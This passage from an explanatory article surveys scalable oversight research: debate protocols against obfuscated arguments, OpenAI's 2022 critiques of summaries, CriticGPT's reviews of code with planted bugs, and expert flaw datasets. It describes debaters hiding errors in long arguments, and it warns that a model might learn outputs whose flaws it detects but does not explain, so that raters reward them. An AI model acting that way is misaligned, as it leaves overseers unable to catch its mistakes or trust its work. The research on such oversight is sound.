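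Barnes and Christiano give examples but don't measure a success rate. They also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples do show that the problem occurs in ordinary debates between people. Earlier researchers had known of it mainly as a theoretical possibility. It also affects schemes without an opponent, such as amplification. If the model can't answer some of the subquestions, nobody can tell a bad way of dividing the question from a good one without working through all of it.

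### Writing out the whole argument

Obfuscation is possible because Alice can make a sweeping claim and expand only the part that Bob disputes. *Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes this option by requiring that the debaters be able to write out all the reasoning behind an answer, in steps that a careful person could check. Bob can carry out the same reasoning, compare the results and point to a step where Alice went wrong. The judge then has to check only that step.

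The name means that both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently. In the simplest version, the debaters follow explicit instructions that take *T* steps. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than carrying out the instructions once. The number of human judgements stays constant as *T* grows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. An expert would take far too long to read every contract in full during training, but in this scheme she reads only a small, fixed number of sentences from each. After training, Bob still reviews Alice's drafts, and users accept a draft without asking a person if he finds no flaw.

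The requirement rules out Alice's argument about RSA-2048. To prove by trial division that the number has no factors, she would have to write out a division for every candidate up to its square root, roughly 10³⁰⁸. Nobody could write out that many divisions, so she can't hide an error among them.

Honest arguments that are too long to write out become unusable too. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, people can trust a conclusion only if the debaters could write down its whole proof and an efficient checker could verify it. Complexity theorists call this class of problems MA, and it is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE or NEXP. For a large program, the programmer model would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Ordinary debate was attractive because it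 seemed to avoid this work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used two competing models because the classical results on checking a single powerful prover fail when the computation relies on human judgement that nobody can describe as a program. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single prover and develops efficient protocols for computations that consult such judgements. It also discusses obfuscated arguments as one of debate's limitations.

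### Asking how likely each step is

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first published in June 2025, keeps the short debates but gives Bob an easier job. As the estimator, he gives probabilities instead of looking for the false step, and Alice, the prover, has to show that they are wrong. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that is larger on average the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
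2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of others.
4. The rules compare Bob's new probabilities with his previous one. If they don't fit together, Alice gains if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one.
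5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues from step 2 with that claim.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the truth and whether she named the right direction.

The rewards are zero-sum, as in ordinary debate. They grow each round, so if Bob lies early and Alice exposes him later, she gains more than she lost to his lies.

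The false argument with 100 steps shows why this helps. Bob says that each step is 99% likely but that exactly one of them is false, which gives the conclusion a probability of zero. These statements are consistent, so Alice can't gain by comparing them. She has to pick a step and predict which way Bob is wrong about it. Suppose she says that his 99% is too low. The step is true in 99 cases out of 100, and she then gains 0.01. In the remaining case, she loses 0.99. Her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Saying that 99% is too high also gives an average of zero, so Bob has defeated the argument without knowing which step is false.

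This works only if Alice doesn't know where the faulty step is either. If she did, she could choose that step, say that Bob's probability is too high and gain 0.99. The protocol therefore assumes that Bob can draw on the same abilities as Alice, for example because both are copies of one model. The guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model, as Irving confirmed in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work.

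The main theorem has two parts. In both, *d* is the number of times the debate moves to a smaller claim, and ρ measures how sensitive a claim is to errors in the smaller claims that support it.

- If Alice knows the answer to every claim in her argument and the argument is stable (its sensitivity is at most ρ), she can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to *c*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. Here *c* is the share of questions that she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by computing more.

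If Alice is right about every question, she can earn the full 1/ρ^(*d*+1). If she is right about 80% of them, she can earn at most 80% of that, plus the margin, so she does best by answering correctly wherever she can. The upper limit holds even for unstable arguments, so Alice can't gain by making a false argument fragile or obscure.

### Arguments that one error can overturn

A factor ρ measures an argument's stability. If each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument.

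The definition is easiest to see with a claim about published research. Suppose a judge will accept that a drug works if most of 99 studies are sound and support it. Alice can claim that 66 do, or that only 50 do. The table compares these arguments with the chain of 100 steps:

| Alice's argument | False claims needed to overturn it | Sensitivity ρ | Chance that a random check finds a false claim, if the conclusion is false |
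|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps that must all be true | 1 | 100 | At least 1% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |

If Alice claims 66 supporting studies but the drug lacks a majority, at least 17 of the 66 are unsound or don't support it. If Bob checks ten of the 66 at random, he finds at least one such study about 96% of the time. If Alice claims only 50, one false claim is enough to overturn the majority, and ten random checks may find it only 20% of the time.

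The protocol protects an honest Alice from a lying Bob only if her argument is stable. Suppose all 100 steps in her argument are true. Bob can still say that each is 99% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. His probability for each step is off by only one percentage point, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion. If the argument is split only once and the rewards are set for ρ = 4, Alice earns 0.01, hardly more than she would for a false argument. A stable argument would have guaranteed her at least 1/16.

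In most mathematical proofs, a single wrong step can invalidate everything that follows. "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" therefore suggests that future protocols might require machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use probabilities for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving explain that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. But the judge must have some reason to believe that the evidence is independent. For example, if five studies of a drug all use one hospital's records, an error in those records can overturn all five.

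Barnes praised the technical work but argued in the same discussion that it shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. She thought the hard part had always been accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since anyone can avoid false arguments by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. She conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. The protocol's usefulness therefore depends on how many important questions have arguments that are both short and stable, and nobody has measured this.

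A later protocol suggests that better rules alone won't remove the restriction. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice says which of her supporting claims are true, and Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a claim at random, with carefully chosen odds, and the debate continues there. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question, whereas the 2025 protocol guarantees correct answers only on average over many questions. But if the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels, the number of debates Bob needs still grows in proportion to ρ^*d*. The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses only human judgements and assumes nothing about how people make them. To handle more sensitive arguments, researchers would have to make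 further assumptions about those judgements.

### From the theorem to a trained model

According to the July 2026 version, the definition of stability in an earlier preprint was wrong, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three researchers who joined the project found and fixed the mistake.

Even the corrected theorem doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It proves that he has a good strategy by describing a procedure for constructing it, but each step requires the correct answers, which nobody could compute in a reasonable time. The upper limit on Bob's work also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each split. With ten claims this factor is about a billion, so the theorem is meant for splits into only a few claims. Bob also has to adapt to Alice's strategy, so the paper recommends updating him several times for every update to her.

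The judge must also be right about the last claim. One reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if people consistently rated pleasant claims as more probable. Irving replied that debate is a way to speed up a very large human evaluation. If people make systematic errors, the full evaluation may itself be wrong, and a faster version can reproduce the error. Some protocols may tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, but he called the problem a big issue that needs more work.

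Buhl and colleagues make these gaps explicit in their safety case, the structured argument that a developer would use to show that a model is safe. It has four ingredients: debate, guarantees that the models explore good strategies during training, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Together these are supposed to ensure that training rewards the right behaviour. Continued training while the model is in use is then supposed to make it behave that way well enough for low-stakes work, where no single mistake is a disaster. The safety case thus assumes a solution to obfuscated arguments, and because it relies on prover-estimator debate for that solution, it also assumes that stable arguments exist.

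### A first test on models

Most experiments with debating models don't test any of this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for example, uses a different protocol and compares debate with showing a judge only the answer or one model's advice. Irving said in 2025 that later experiments on scalable oversight were too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first attempt to train models with the full prover-estimator protocol. They used questions with known answers about long passages of text. Copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model played both roles, and two stronger models took the place of the human judge. In each of up to 100 rounds, they trained Bob to give more accurate probabilities. Every fifth round, they also trained Alice to earn more reward.

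Neither model clearly learned its role. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no lasting improvement. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and training hardly changed the model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the middle-sized version, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed close to 50% even though he could read the passage.

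Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the rewards in the theory and the way language models learn, and argue that the small size of the models doesn't fully explain it. Their experiment can't establish this, because models that fail to divide a question into relevant parts don't meet the theorem's conditions, and much stronger models were available by 2026. Guan and Hou say that the result doesn't refute the protocol. They also kept the debates short and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. They propose testing this with longer debates and planted errors once the models can learn the basic game.

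## OpenAI's 2022 study of critiques of summaries

In 2022, OpenAI ran the first large experiment on how reliably people judge critiques. Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries. They paid contractors, whom they call labelers, to use and judge the critiques. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* announced the results in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. The models were from GPT-3's generation and learned only by imitating people's examples and verdicts. Newer models write much better critiques, so the success rates are out of date, but the trouble the researchers had in deciding whether a critique was right is much less dated.

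### Four tasks for one model

Labelers read a short story, an encyclopedia entry or a news article and wrote questions about it, each asking for a summary of one aspect. One question asks for the setting of a story about a quiet king called Steve, who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The model learned four main tasks from such material:

| Task | What the model has to produce | In the example |
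|---|---|---|
| Answer | A summary that answers the question | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom |
| Critiqueability | Yes or no: does the summary have a flaw? | Yes |
| Critique | A description of one flaw | The summary should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Helpfulness | Yes or no: is this critique valid and helpful? | Yes |

Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on all four tasks, so that the critic would be able to find any mistake the summariser could recognise. To collect examples of the helpfulness task, they showed labelers between 8 and 16 model-written critiques of a summary and asked which were helpful. The training data for summaries contained about 42,000 of these judgments and about 15,000 critiques. The trained model could give any critique a *helpfulness score*, its estimate of the probability that a labeler would call the critique helpful.

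The labelers were thus the raters, and the chain of critiques ended with them. Unlike raters of harder work, they could always go back to the text. OpenAI concedes that summarization isn't difficult for people, who need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

### More flaws with help

In the main experiment, labelers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, longer than those used in training. Some labelers worked alone. Others saw eight distinct critiques by the best model, sorted by helpfulness score, with the score beside each one. They could copy a critique into their own list and edit it.

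Labelers given critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for labelers working alone, and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most concerned missing information, but the number of major and critical flaws rose too. In an earlier trial, labelers found 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and the time they took hardly changed.

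Labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they copied. This could mean that the model's wording was good, or that labelers accepted it without much thought. In separate tests, labelers judged even the best model's critiques helpful considerably less often than critiques written by people, so they had many unhelpful ones to reject.

### Planting a flaw and recording it

Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that a labeler shown eight critiques may accept some that are wrong. Those would lengthen her list of flaws and lower her rating of the summary, just as correct critiques would.

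To test for this, the researchers asked some labelers to write two summaries for the same question, an honest one and a misleading one with a hard-to-detect flaw. The writer recorded the intended flaw (usually there was just one). After other labelers criticised the misleading summary, the writer checked whether they had found that flaw and judged whether each of their other critiques was valid.

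One such summary was about the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. In the writer's honest version, the ministry prevented offences by "the police service and ministry staff", and the misleading version replaced the police with judges. A labeler without help complained only that the summary left out other duties. A labeler with help identified the planted flaw by copying the model's critique that the ministry isn't responsible for preventing offences by judges.

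Help didn't always lead labelers to the planted flaw. In a summary of the Isle of Man Treasury's responsibilities, the writer had deliberately deleted the fact that there were almost 50 of them. Neither the labeler with help nor the one without it noticed the omission. The labeler without help objected to an unnecessary sentence about staff numbers. The other accepted a critique about the difference between the Treasury and its customs division, although the model had given that critique a helpfulness score of only 0.04.

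Over all the misleading summaries, the results were as follows:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first two percentages each have a standard error of five points, so the difference between them is about two and a half times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. This difference shows that the critiques led labelers to real flaws. But it doesn't rule out that labelers accepted critiques uncritically, because a labeler who copied all eight without reading them would also find the planted flaw whenever the model had named it. The share of valid critiques is better evidence against this, because it hardly changed and would probably have fallen if labelers had copied indiscriminately.

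The figures imply that labelers submitted about 0.85 critiques per summary without help and 1.35 with it. The share of invalid critiques stayed about the same, so their number rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Help let labelers find more, but it didn't make them better at telling valid critiques from invalid ones.

The planted flaw is ground truth because the writer put it there, but the validity of every other critique is one person's opinion. The writer knew the text well, and a writer who was too strict would lower both shares, so the comparison between 71% and 73% is more reliable than either number alone. However, a critique misleading enough to fool the labeler may also fool the writer, which would hide the effect the check was meant to detect. Writers and labelers also disagreed about how much a flaw mattered. The writer of the Azerbaijan summary graded the planted flaw as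 minor, but the labeler who found it graded it as major.

Every summary in this test also had a real flaw, so the test can't show how labelers would treat plausible complaints about a flawless summary. OpenAI later used planted bugs in the same way to study critiques of code.

A more direct test would measure whether critiques help people judge summaries correctly. Saunders and colleagues tried this first, asking labelers to compare summaries and treating the combined opinion of five unassisted people as the correct verdict. Critiques written by people made a single labeler more accurate, but those written by the model made a small difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers abandoned the experiment because it needed far more labels.

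In the Alignment Forum post *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team considered the planted flaws the study's cleanest evaluation and found the control for time less satisfying. The former colleague thought the work was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting, but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach is promising for alignment in practice.

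Researchers have since observed the kind of uncritical acceptance that worried Saunders and colleagues. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini, with different kinds of help from another model. On the 280 sentences where the helper was least confident, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the helper was right, compared with 71% for people without help. When the helper was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The labelers in 2022 had received similar help, a written critique with a score next to it.

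### Does 75% agreement show that critiques are hard to judge?

When labelers compared critiques to decide which was more helpful, they agreed 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries. If critiques were easier to judge than summaries, one might expect labelers to agree about them more often.

The 75% agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people choosing between two options by coin toss would agree half the time. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, warns that raw agreement can overstate reliability and recommends correcting for chance. One common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa here is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

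Raw agreement can be much higher and kappa nearly the same. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of language models that review code for computer hardware, used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether the reviewers had given the right reasons for rejecting faulty code. The two judges agreed 93% of the time, but kappa was only 0.54. Most of the reasons were sound, so both judges usually approved them and would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance.

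Even with this correction, agreement doesn't measure difficulty. Two quite different situations would produce the 75% that Saunders and colleagues report:

- Every comparison is moderately hard. Each labeler independently picks the better critique about 85% of the time, so two labelers agree in 0.85² + 0.15², or roughly 75%, of cases.
- Half the comparisons are easy and the other half have no clear winner. Labelers always agree on the easy ones and agree by chance on half of the others, which also gives 75%.

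In the second situation, every critique could be trivial to check. One summary in the study's published samples mentions Noël Oakeshott's four children. One critique is that it omits their names, and another is that it omits that they were two sons and two daughters. A labeler marked both as helpful. Anyone with the text can confirm both in seconds and still have no good reason to rank one above the other.

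Data from biomedical text annotation also suggest that agreement and difficulty are different things. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) measured difficulty in its training data by how far workers' labels departed from a model's predictions. This measure had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the workers' agreement with each other.

People can also agree and be wrong. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) points out that annotators may share a bias, for example by all misreading the guidelines in the same way. If every labeler always preferred the longer critique, they would agree perfectly without judging whether the critiques were valid.

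Some of the disagreement in the 2022 study probably came from inconsistent labeling. One summary was of a story about a world with an eighth day, and several critiques said that it left out a group called the Transitioners. The published labels mark "The answer could mention the Transitioners" as helpful, but not the same critique with "should", though both take the same knowledge to judge. Perhaps the labeler thought "should" was too strong, or didn't want to approve the same point twice.

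The 75% figures therefore neither support nor refute the assumption that critiques are easier to judge than summaries. Testing it would require measuring how often and how quickly people correctly judge critiques and summaries whose quality is known independently.

### Scoring a summary by its most convincing critique

Saunders and colleagues also tested how well two-step debate would work as a training signal, without training a model on it. In two-step debate, a person accepts a summary only if its critique fails. The researchers used the pairs of honest and misleading summaries, so they knew the correct choice in each pair.

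The study compared two ways of choosing the honest summary. The direct way was to ask the model for the probability that each summary had a flaw and choose the summary with the lower probability. The other way was to have the model write several critiques of each summary, keep the one with the highest helpfulness score, and choose the summary whose best critique scored lower. In this test, the helpfulness score was used in place of human judgment of the critiques.

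The second method improved as the model wrote more critiques, but it levelled off and never matched the direct method. One reason may be that more attempts also give the critic more chances to find a petty complaint about the honest summary. In the published scores, for example, the model gave 0.95 to the complaint that the Oakeshott summary left out the children's names. It gave only 0.74 to a critique of a misleading summary in which soldiers came to take a girl's mother, when in the story they took her father. The writer had graded that flaw as critical.

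Saunders and colleagues suspected the same weakness, and expected a model trained to predict how severe a flaw is to do better than one trained to predict whether a critique is helpful. They added that larger models might change the result, and that summaries may have been the wrong material for the test. If labelers miss flaws only through occasional carelessness, a model with enough training data can still learn to score summaries well, because the mistakes are random. But if labelers all overlook the same kind of flaw, more of their labels won't help, though critiques might. The researchers suggested trying logical formulas with two alternating moves, where a model could easily learn to judge a critique but not to judge an answer directly.

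In a related comparison, people judged the critiques themselves. Judging eight critiques of each summary and using the most serious valid one picked out better summaries than judging only the critique with the highest helpfulness score. It still seemed to do worse than the model's direct score.

### Flaws that a model can detect but not explain

A direct score that beats critiques suggests that the model can detect flaws which it doesn't put into words. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having the model write two summaries for the same question and choosing between them in two ways:

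1. The model scores both summaries for flaws, and the researchers keep the one with the lower score.
2. The model writes one critique of each summary. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the summary with the less serious flaw.

Labelers then judged the quality of the summaries that each method had selected. The first method selected better summaries, which means the models could recognise problems that, in OpenAI's words, they "can't or don't articulate". The gap between what the models could recognise and what they could explain was about the same for small and large models.

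An unexplained flaw is a serious problem for a rater because she has to search the whole output for it. A model that can report only that something is wrong is like the debater who knows that an argument contains an error but can't find it. Saunders and colleagues warned that a model might learn to produce outputs whose flaws it could detect but not explain. People would then reward those outputs.

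However, the model could produce its direct score without detecting a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it may recognise the style of a labeler who tends to write poor summaries and guess from that, in which case the critic has no flaw to describe. Their measurement also relied on labelers to judge which summaries were better, and the main experiment had shown that labelers overlook flaws.

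Newer models can also give a correct verdict for a wrong reason. In one case from *RTLReviewBench*, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected hardware code with a faulty reset, but they blamed a legal construct and didn't mention the reset. Anyone who counted only verdicts would credit them with finding the bug. *RealCritic* (2025), a test of models' critiques, raises the same problem with earlier tests that graded a critique by whether its verdict on the solution was correct, which let poor critiques pass as good ones.

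Saunders and colleagues argue that critics are worth training even if a direct score works better. They give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet. People who label programs as safe or unsafe would label the vulnerable ones as safe, and a model trained on those labels would learn the same mistake. A critic might still describe the vulnerability to someone who could then confirm it. This works only if the critic can explain the flaw, which is why the researchers wanted to close the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them.

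### Tasks with a known correct answer

The researchers repeated their measurements on four artificial tasks, in which a program decided whether each answer and each critique was correct. They chose tasks where they expected critiques to be easier to judge than answers. How much easier depends on the task:

| Task | Example of a critique | What a person would have to do to judge it |
|---|---|---|
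| Add two six-digit numbers | In 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629, the second digit of the answer should be 4 | Add 5 and 9, and check that nothing carries over from the column to the right |
| Give each letter in a formula the value true or false so that every clause holds | The clause "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*" fails | Look up three values |
| Put a list of words in alphabetical order | "Evolve" and "estimate" are in the wrong order | Compare two words |
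| Answer several questions about a text | The answer to question 2 should be A | Read the text and answer question 2 |

The formula is the clearest case. In the example, *g* is true while *f* and *a* are false, so all three parts of the clause fail. The rater needs only the critique and these three values. She doesn't have to look at the other clauses or know how to find values that satisfy all of them.

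In the reading task, by contrast, question 2 of the example asks how many tips the writer of the text gives. The model answered three, and the critic claims that the answer should be two. The rater has to read the text, count the tips and decide what the writer would count as a separate tip. The critique saves her from checking the other questions but doesn't help her check this one. A critic could have listed the tips for her to compare with the text.

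In the experiment, this difference disappeared because a program with the answer key judged every critique. For the reading task and for addition, selecting answers by their critiques worked better than selecting them by the model's direct score. Saunders and colleagues suspect that this is because the critic could raise uncertain objections and the program would reject the wrong ones. They consider this a real advantage of having someone check the critiques. But getting this advantage takes little work only when critiques are easy to check, and a person without the answer key would have to go back to the text for every uncertain objection.

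The direct score still did better than the critic on the formulas, even though critiques of them are trivial to check. A valid critique had to name a clause that failed, and the model could sometimes tell that an answer was wrong without being able to name one.

### Adding quotations

Quotations could make critiques of summaries easier to check by showing the rater where to look. Saunders and colleagues retrained their model to support its critiques with quotations from the summary or the original text. When a labeler clicked on a critique, its quotations were highlighted and she could jump to them.

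The quotations saved labelers a little under a minute per task but did not affect the number of flaws they found. Highlighting the longest strings of words that a critique and the text had in common, which a simple program can do, saved almost as much time.

These results concern speed and the number of critiques, so they don't show whether quotations helped labelers reject invalid critiques. The effect of quotations may also depend on the type of critique. Most of the model's critiques were about missing information. A quotation can prove that the text contains a fact, and the labeler can quickly see that a one-paragraph summary omits it, but she still has to decide whether the summary should have included it.

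Jain and colleagues did measure accuracy. Of the forms of help they tested, only one made people significantly more accurate on the 280 difficult sentences, raising accuracy from 69% to 73%. It showed search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, without the helper's reasoning or verdict. With this help, people did better where the helper's own verdict was right and no worse where it was wrong.

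When the researchers tested the same pool of people again after more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%, and the quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy on the difficult ones. Showing the helper's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made people less accurate than they were without help.

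## OpenAI's 2024 study of critiques of code with planted bugs

In the 2022 study of summaries, planted flaws were only a check on the main results. Another OpenAI team used planted flaws to train a critic in 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code written by ChatGPT. Current models are far better at programming than either of these.

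### A bug with a written description

The team took programming questions and ChatGPT's answers from OpenAI's training data and paid contractors to put subtle bugs into the answers. In one example, ChatGPT had correctly written a function that makes several separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to make one list and repeat it, so a number added to one of the lists appears in all of them. She described the bug as if she had caught it while reviewing a colleague's code.

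Suppose one critic writes that all the lists share their contents, and another that the function's name isn't descriptive. Without a record of the bug, a rater has to work out whether each complaint is true, which matters more, and whether both critics missed something worse. With the contractor's description of the bug, she only has to check whether a critique describes the same problem, a measure McAleese and colleagues call *critique-bug inclusion*. She doesn't need to know how Python repeats a list, because the description serves as the ground truth and the recursion stops there.

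Contractors tested each bug on an existing critic to avoid planting obvious ones. They asked the critic for three critiques and tried to find a bug that at least one of them missed. The researchers updated this critic twice during the work.

Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the answer was an ordinary low-rated one, but agreed considerably more when it had a planted bug and they could read the bug's description. The descriptions helped, but part of the increase may have come from planted bugs being more severe on average, since it is easier to prefer a critique that catches a severe bug.

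### Training the critic and lengthening its critiques

After planting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the program, three by models and one made from her own description. She answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 usually meant that she was unsure:

- Does the critique mention the planted bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a trivial complaint?
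- Does it contain an invented problem?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it compared with the others?

The contractor's record is enough to settle only whether a critique caught the planted bug. OpenAI fitted a reward model to her overall ranking of the critiques and trained CriticGPT against that model. Catching the planted bug raised a critique's rank, but an invented problem could also raise it if the contractor believed the problem was real.

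In automated tests, where GPT-4 took the place of the raters, critics trained only on unaltered answers still did much worse than critics trained with planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters disagreed too much about the unaltered answers to produce a good reward model.

Reinforcement learning made the critic cautious. It invented fewer problems, but it also overlooked some that ChatGPT would have reported. The researchers therefore added a search when the critic is in use. The search forces the critic to quote more passages of the answer and comment on them, draws 28 samples for each answer, and keeps the critique with the highest total:

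total = reward model's score + *m* × number of quoted passages

A higher *m* favors critiques that quote more passages. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique that quotes two passages and 0.7 to one that quotes five. With *m* = 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the search keeps the short critique. With *m* = 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, so it keeps the long one.

A longer critique is more likely to mention any particular bug, but also more likely to include invented problems and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by changing *m*, but they didn't know which setting was best. Finding out would have meant collecting new ratings and training a new programming model for every setting, which was too expensive. Their standard setting produced four quoted passages on average.

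### People, models and the two together

The contractors who wrote critiques reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code and consult manuals. ChatGPT and CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, starting with the most important: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find.

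The team also tested the critics on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier rater had noticed. On these natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT to an unaided person 63% of the time and to ChatGPT 63% of the time. They preferred a person with CriticGPT's help to a person without it 60% of the time. Such preferences partly reflect style, so the separate ratings for completeness and false alarms are more informative:

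| Who wrote the critique | Leaves out no severe problem | Invented problems and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Least often | Fewest |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as often as CriticGPT alone | More than a person alone, fewer than CriticGPT |
| CriticGPT | More often than ChatGPT | Fewer than ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT | More often than a person alone | Most |

Contractors who had CriticGPT's help started from its critique, which they could edit, cut or extend. They deleted comments more often than they added them, so they mainly filtered its comments, but they didn't remove every false alarm. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that raters sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about a problem that the model invented.

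The team also used the planted bugs to revisit the gap the 2022 study had found between detecting a flaw and explaining it. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models only to tell altered code from unaltered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critics can therefore find bugs that a model trained only to give a yes-or-no verdict misses.

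### Complaints that the record doesn't cover

As with the planted flaws of 2022, the record covers only one flaw, and raters have to judge a critique's other complaints without it.

One of the published samples shows how hard it can be to rate a critique. The task was to write two functions to encrypt and decrypt a text. One of CriticGPT's comments was that the program loads its encryption library under a name that could clash with an outdated, insecure library. Another was that the program discards a tag that would reveal whether someone had altered the message. A rater has to know how the two libraries are packaged to judge the first comment. For the second, she has to know what the tag does and decide whether a request for encryption includes protection against alteration. McAleese and colleagues write that at least one of the comments describes an invented bug, but they don't identify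 it.

A contractor who doesn't know a library may also accept an invented bug in it. Having 50 minutes helps only if she can learn what she needs in that time. The reported numbers of invented problems therefore count what raters judged to be invented. The raters may have missed some invented problems and dismissed obscure complaints that were true. DeepSeekMath-V2, a later system for mathematical proofs, uses a trained meta-verifier to penalise invented flaws.

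The natural bugs in the study were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to catch, but the team had chosen natural bugs that someone had already caught. Neither set includes bugs that ChatGPT made and nobody noticed, which are the ones people most need a critic to find. Training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave many kinds of error out of its critiques because contractors rarely planted them. The programs were short, and the team didn't study bugs spread over many lines.

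When nobody has planted a bug, a person has to judge the critique. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers first called flawless. CriticGPT probably found many real problems this way, but the percentages exaggerate its effect if contractors believed some critiques that were wrong. The 24% also covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

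In programming competitions, tests determine whether a solution is correct, so researchers don't have to rely on raters' judgments. The team gave contractors one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked them to pick the correct one within 20 minutes without running any code. Critiques of both solutions by an early critic didn't significantly help. The problems were so hard that the researchers had needed many attempts to obtain correct solutions, and they suspect that a critic with only one attempt couldn't find the remaining bugs.

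### Expert records of flaws in harder work

To study oversight beyond short programs, researchers need recorded flaws in work that takes expertise to judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, published five such datasets:

| Dataset | Flawed material | Who checked or recorded the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and other technical subjects, with errors planted by GPT-4 | The researchers |
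| GPQA Diamond Plus | Deliberately misleading solutions to advanced science questions | 20 scientists, 17 with a relevant PhD |
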